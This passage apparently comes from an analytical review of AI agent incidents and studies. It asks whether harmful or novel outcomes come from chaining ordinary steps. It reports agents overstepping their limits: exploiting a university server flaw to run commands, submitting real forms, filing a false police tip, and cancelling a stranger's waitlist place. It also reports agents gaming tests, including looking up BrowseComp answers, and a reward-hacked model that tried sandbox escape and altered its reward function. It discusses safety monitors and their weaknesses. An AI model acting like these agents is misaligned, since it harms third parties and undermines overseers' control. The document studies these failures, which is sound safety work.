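2. Did the run end in a state that training would almost never have produced?
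3. Did the agent act competently?
4. Could reward training have taught the strategy directly?

The way ordinary actions add up can fully explain a run only if every step was ordinary, the end state was improbable, and reward training had not taught the agent to go there. If the agent acted competently in such a run, it was following a strategy that no one had demonstrated. Otherwise, it reached the end state by accident.

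### Leaks made of office routine

Many harmful runs don't involve unfamiliar states or strategies. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. It searches the customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves what it needs in a working file and sends the summary through an outside email service. If the email includes the raw records, the agent has leaked them, although a reviewer would probably have approved each step.

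To study such sequences, Dhodapkar and Pishori had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 office and programming tasks on a simulated computer. They ran most tasks about nine times, for a total of 357 runs averaging eight steps each. After every step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether anyone could undo its actions. Twelve fixed rules turned these records into one of five risk levels. An agent reaches the worst level, "violated", if it has read sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network, such as sending an email.

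They modelled the changes between levels as a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of the next level depends only on the present one. These are the probabilities they estimated for a single step:

| Present level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
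| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The risk of a violation over several steps is the sum of the probabilities of each path that leads to one. An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step. It can also stay at the mild level and commit the violation one step later (0.74 × 13%), or pass through the elevated level first (0.13 × 7%). Its total risk is about 23.5% over two steps and 46% over five.

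These averages combine kinds of task with very different violation rates. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 runs on data handling. Only 4 of 90 system-administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs ended in one. Once an agent on a communication task reached the mild level, it had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. On the technical tasks, that chance stayed below 5% whatever level the agent had reached.

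Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows from how they set up the model and is weak evidence about agents. The chain has no level for "task finished", no path leads out of "violated", and every other level has some path to "violated". In any such chain, the probability of a violation approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. They point out that real agents finish their tasks and stop, and 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation.

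The labels are a more serious weakness. The rules check whether the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained. An agent that removes every name and sends a harmless summary gets the same label as one that pastes in the whole customer file. On a communication task, doing the job may often count as a violation, which would explain the 100% rate.

The same problem makes it hard to judge the monitor that Dhodapkar and Pishori built from the chain, which raises an alarm when a violation becomes likely. In 72 runs set aside for testing, it caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps early, and raised a false alarm in 4 of the 34 runs without a violation. But the monitor is also given the type of task. Flagging every communication and data-handling task before the agent did anything would have worked about as well, catching 97% of the violations across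 all 357 runs, with false alarms in 12% of the other runs.

A comparison with a second language model, which judged each step without seeing the earlier ones, is more relevant to the pessimist claim. The model objected to at least one step in 20 of the 38 runs with violations and in 13 of the 34 without, so its verdicts on single steps were weak predictors of how the run would end. When it also saw the three latest actions, it caught two more violations but raised three more false alarms. Noisy labels may account for part of this, since some runs labeled as having violations may not have had any.

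None of this is novel in the sense of being improbable, since people often email the wrong attachment. But the study supports the premise that a run can be harmful when no step looks harmful, and it suggests that the tools and the task contribute a lot to the harm. An agent with confidential files, an email account and an instruction to send something could leak those files with a single mistake.

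### Steps that agents leave out

Checking each action also can't detect a missing one. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses *obligation* for a step that safety requires and the agent hasn't taken. For example, an agent may be allowed to use a secret key for its task, but if it doesn't delete its copy afterwards, other people may find the key.

In one real run, an agent based on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a "remember me" option to the login page of a program for managing backups. It changed the login code, ran the relevant tests and stopped when they passed. Every edit was a sensible part of the job, but the agent hadn't made the server reject expired sessions, so somebody with an old login cookie could still get in.

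Feng and colleagues looked at how common this is on SusVibes, a set of programming tasks with separate tests for whether the code works and whether it is secure. They counted only runs whose code worked, and used another language model to work out why the insecure ones had failed:

| Model | Insecure code | Forbidden action | Unfulfilled obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 33.5% | 45.6% |
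| GLM-5.3 | 80.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |

Some runs contained both kinds of failure. For GLM-5.3, about half of all runs counted were insecure without containing any forbidden action, so even a perfect detector of forbidden actions would have passed them. The exact split is uncertain because the category often depends on how the failure is described. For example, one could also describe the login change as a forbidden action, that of releasing login code without an expiry check.

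Feng and colleagues then tested 14 models as reviewers on 240 complete runs, in half of which the agent had left obligations unfulfilled. Two software engineers had checked the answer key. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of the missing steps, and no model listed them exactly right in more than 10% of runs. Reviewers did worse when an obligation had arisen early in the run and when there were several at once. This matters most for long runs, because an agent that works for 300 steps has more time to pick up obligations and more text between each one and the end. A smaller model that the team trained for this task found 58%. With its help, an agent finished 15.1% of tasks securely, up from 6.5%, but most tasks were still insecure or unfinished.

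Programmers forgot expiry checks long before language models existed, and this alone could explain why a model trained on their code omits them too. Reward training may make the problem worse. If an agent is rewarded once the functional tests pass, the reward doesn't train it to do anything further. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but comparing the same model before and after reward training would help.

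### Ways around an obstacle

In some runs, agents used strategies that their developers hadn't foreseen. BrowseComp is a test in which an agent has to find obscure facts on the web, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized the test during a long search. The length of the search may well have mattered. At the first step, the prompt contains only a strangely specific question. After many failed searches, it also contains a record of those failures, which is evidence that somebody wrote the question to be hard. Looking up the test is then not very different from the searches the agent has already been doing.

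Anthropic later corrected the model's scores. In the version of the test where several copies of the model work together, an improved check found 11 answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked answers and reran the 11 questions. The model still got 8 of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Losing three answers lowered the score by 0.24 points, so the 11 questions were just under 1% of the test. Some of these cases may not have involved recognizing the test, because an agent can also come across a leaked answer by chance. The rerun also suggests that the model usually had the ability to find the answer properly, even when it took the shortcut.

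Training that rewards correct answers could have taught this strategy directly, since a leaked answer earns the same reward as one the agent worked out. But it may not have, because a model that had only read about AI tests might also have made the connection.

Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* covers a wider range of runs, all on live websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude gets around a restriction instead of stopping. The longest chain in the article involves Claude Mythos Preview, which was using a university's public analysis tool:

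1. The tool returned an error.
2. The model found a script on the university's server that sent back any file it requested.
3. It used the script to copy files, including the script's own code.
4. In that code it found a security flaw that let it run commands on the server.
5. It finished its calculations there.

Looking for another way after an error is ordinary, and so is reading source code. Most data analysts wouldn't run commands on someone else's server through a security flaw, but a model that has seen a great deal of security work may give this step a high probability once it has found the flaw. We can't tell from the report of the run whether this model did. It seems clear that the model was competent at every stage and that the original task gave all five steps a common direction.

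Other cases in the article look more like accidents. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The model may have learned to fill in a form and press the button on practice pages, and it did the same when the environment changed.

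The false police tip is a similar case. Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Posing as a witness, it wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a certain street, but the page contained no description of a suspect. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic thinks the model was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis could change this view.

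Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) dates the tip to July 18. A spam filter stopped it, but Anthropic discovered it only on September 28 and told the police on October 7. A false witness statement in a murder case is surely an improbable state for a model that was practising on forms. The model reached it through one ordinary submission on the wrong page, and the length of the run played no part. The delay is also worrying, because a developer that takes ten weeks to notice a single odd action is unlikely to notice a slow drift sooner.

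A better-known case involves OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act as a personal assistant. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* retells it from a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC. A man told his agent, which ran on Claude, to book a gym class. It reported that it had found a way to book weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. The man was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the first person's place on the list, which moved the man up to third, and said it had been testing whether the booking system checked who was making a cancellation. The agent couldn't reverse the cancellation.

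Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes part of the agent's message. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, treats the case as specification gaming, in which a system meets the wording of a request in a way its user didn't intend. Both sources rely on ABC. The man has since deleted his blog post about the episode, so the details deserve some caution.

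Even if the story is accurate, it's a weak example of chaining. The man had asked for a better place on the list, and the agent tried an action that might give him one. The earlier steps, in which the agent looked for an early booking, mostly taught it how the gym's system worked, and this made the cancellation an obvious thing to try. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the news agency Anadolu that such cases illustrate the problem of alignment but that people shouldn't take each one as evidence of "rogue AI".

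In summer 2026, models from several companies also got out of their test environments and into outside systems. Anthropic found that in the cases involving its own model, Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

Anthropic tested whether reward training teaches this willingness. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news article, describes the experiment. Anthropic had reviewed its reinforcement learning environments and found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could collect by cheating. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked internal systems and other companies' infrastructure, and altered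 its own reward function. Before this training, the model did nothing comparable, and neither did the models Anthropic had released.

Of these cases, this one gives the most direct evidence on the fourth question, because the two versions of the model differed only in the extra training. Anthropic concluded that a lot of successful cheating in training can teach a model to take long series of potentially harmful actions to finish a task. This counts against the idea that chaining ordinary actions is enough to explain the behavior. An agent that has learned to get past obstacles by any means doesn't reach strange states by accident, even if each command it types is common. But the experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, and the released models, whose training presumably included some of them, didn't behave as badly in the simulations. Anthropic also doesn't regard cheating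 in training as the only cause of misalignment.

### New theorems from routine inferences

Unfamiliar results can also be valuable. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a line only if it follows from earlier lines by fixed rules of logic, so the individual steps are all familiar, even though no human had proved the theorem.

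This is perhaps the clearest example of ordinary steps adding up to an extraordinary result, but the fact that each step is ordinary explains little about how the model got there. If there are 20 sensible things to write at each line of a 50-line proof, there are about $10^{65}$ possible sequences. Nearly all of them prove nothing of interest, so picking sensible lines at random would never produce the proof. The model's achievement was choosing a sequence that worked, which took some combination of trained intuition, planning, and trial and error.

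Reward training is a natural source of such intuition, because a program can check a proof and give an exact reward. The published results were also selected after training. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts it posted on October 6 covered only the 372 (about 9%) that the model solved or made progress on. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a day because of a sign error. As in LeCun's model, one wrong step in a proof can ruin everything after it, but a checker can find the step and let the AI try again.

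A finished proof also doesn't record the full run that produced it. The model may have tried and discarded a hundred approaches, and some of those steps may have been far from routine. We would need a record of the whole search to count the proof as a case of typical actions adding up.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the group's standard for its employees, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models analysed a data center at a contractor's level. In research tasks, though, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

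These models can carry out long series of competent steps. Without a checker, the steps mostly led back to familiar ideas, which is broadly consistent with Millidge's reassurance. An agent that is satisfied with its first attempt searches little, and one that overrates its own work can't pick the best of several attempts. The comparison with OpenAI's results is imperfect because the models, tasks and amount of computation all differed. Still, it fits the view that an agent needs reliable feedback to get from ordinary steps to a strategy no one has demonstrated.

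### Attributing a run to chaining

With the available records, one can answer the four questions only roughly:

| Case | Ordinary steps? | Improbable end state? | Competent? | Could reward training have taught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data in an email | Mostly | No | Yes, apart from the leak | Possibly, but the task already asked for the email |
| Missing expiry check | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, by rewarding passed tests |
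| BrowseComp answers | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Yes, by rewarding correct answers |
| Commands on the university's server | Unclear for the last steps | Probably | Yes | Yes, by rewarding finished tasks |
| False police tip | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Gym waiting list | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Yes, by rewarding finished tasks |
| Proof of the conjecture | Yes, in the finished proof | The theorem was new | Yes | Very likely |

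The police tip comes closest to an improbable state that nobody trained for, and the agent chained together very few actions to get there. Reward training is a plausible explanation for every run that was both competent and surprising. These incidents suggest a pattern, but they are too few to establish it, and companies and newspapers chose which ones to publish.

Better data could. Suppose a run ended in some state $E$, such as commands running on the university's server. Let $q_t$ be the probability of ending in $E$ given everything that had happened by step $t$. A developer can estimate it by restarting the agent from that point many times and counting how often it gets to $E$. At the end of the run, $q_T = 1$, so

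$$\ln \frac{1}{q_0} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}$$

The left side measures how surprising the outcome was at the start, and the right side divides that surprise among the steps. If $q_0$ was 1 in 10,000, the total is 9.2 nats. In a pure case of accumulation, 40 steps might each contribute 0.23 nats, so each made the outcome about 26% more likely and none was decisive. If instead a single step raised the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, that step contributed 6.2 nats, or two thirds of the total, and the run is better described as one decisive step with some preparation.

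The developer can split each step further by estimating the probability once after the agent's action and again after the environment's reply. If most of the increase comes from the replies, for example because a server returns any file the agent requests, the environment contributed more to the result than the agent did.

To find out what reward training contributed, the developer would repeat the estimates with a copy of the model from before that training. Suppose the later model reaches $E$ in one run out of 10,000 and the earlier one in one out of 10 million. Reward training then made the outcome 1,000 times as likely. If both models reach it equally often, chaining or the environment is the better explanation. The developer could also restart both models from points along the same run to see where their behavior starts to differ. The Qwen Pilot Team did something similar when it swapped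 tokens between two models.

The total number of runs matters because, with enough of them, rare events will eventually occur even if the agent hasn't drifted. The developer would also have to search the training runs for similar end states, because a state that looks bizarre to an outsider may have been common in training.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that search transcripts of its recent evaluations for attempts to leave the sandbox. But a transcript shows only the path the agent took, not how often it would have turned back. Estimating that requires restarting the agent many times from earlier steps. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 restarts to observe ten times. Restarts also require a copy of the environment at every step, which nobody has for a live website. The simulated tasks of Dhodapkar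 and Pishori would be a much easier place to start, because their runs are short and a simulated computer can return to any earlier state.
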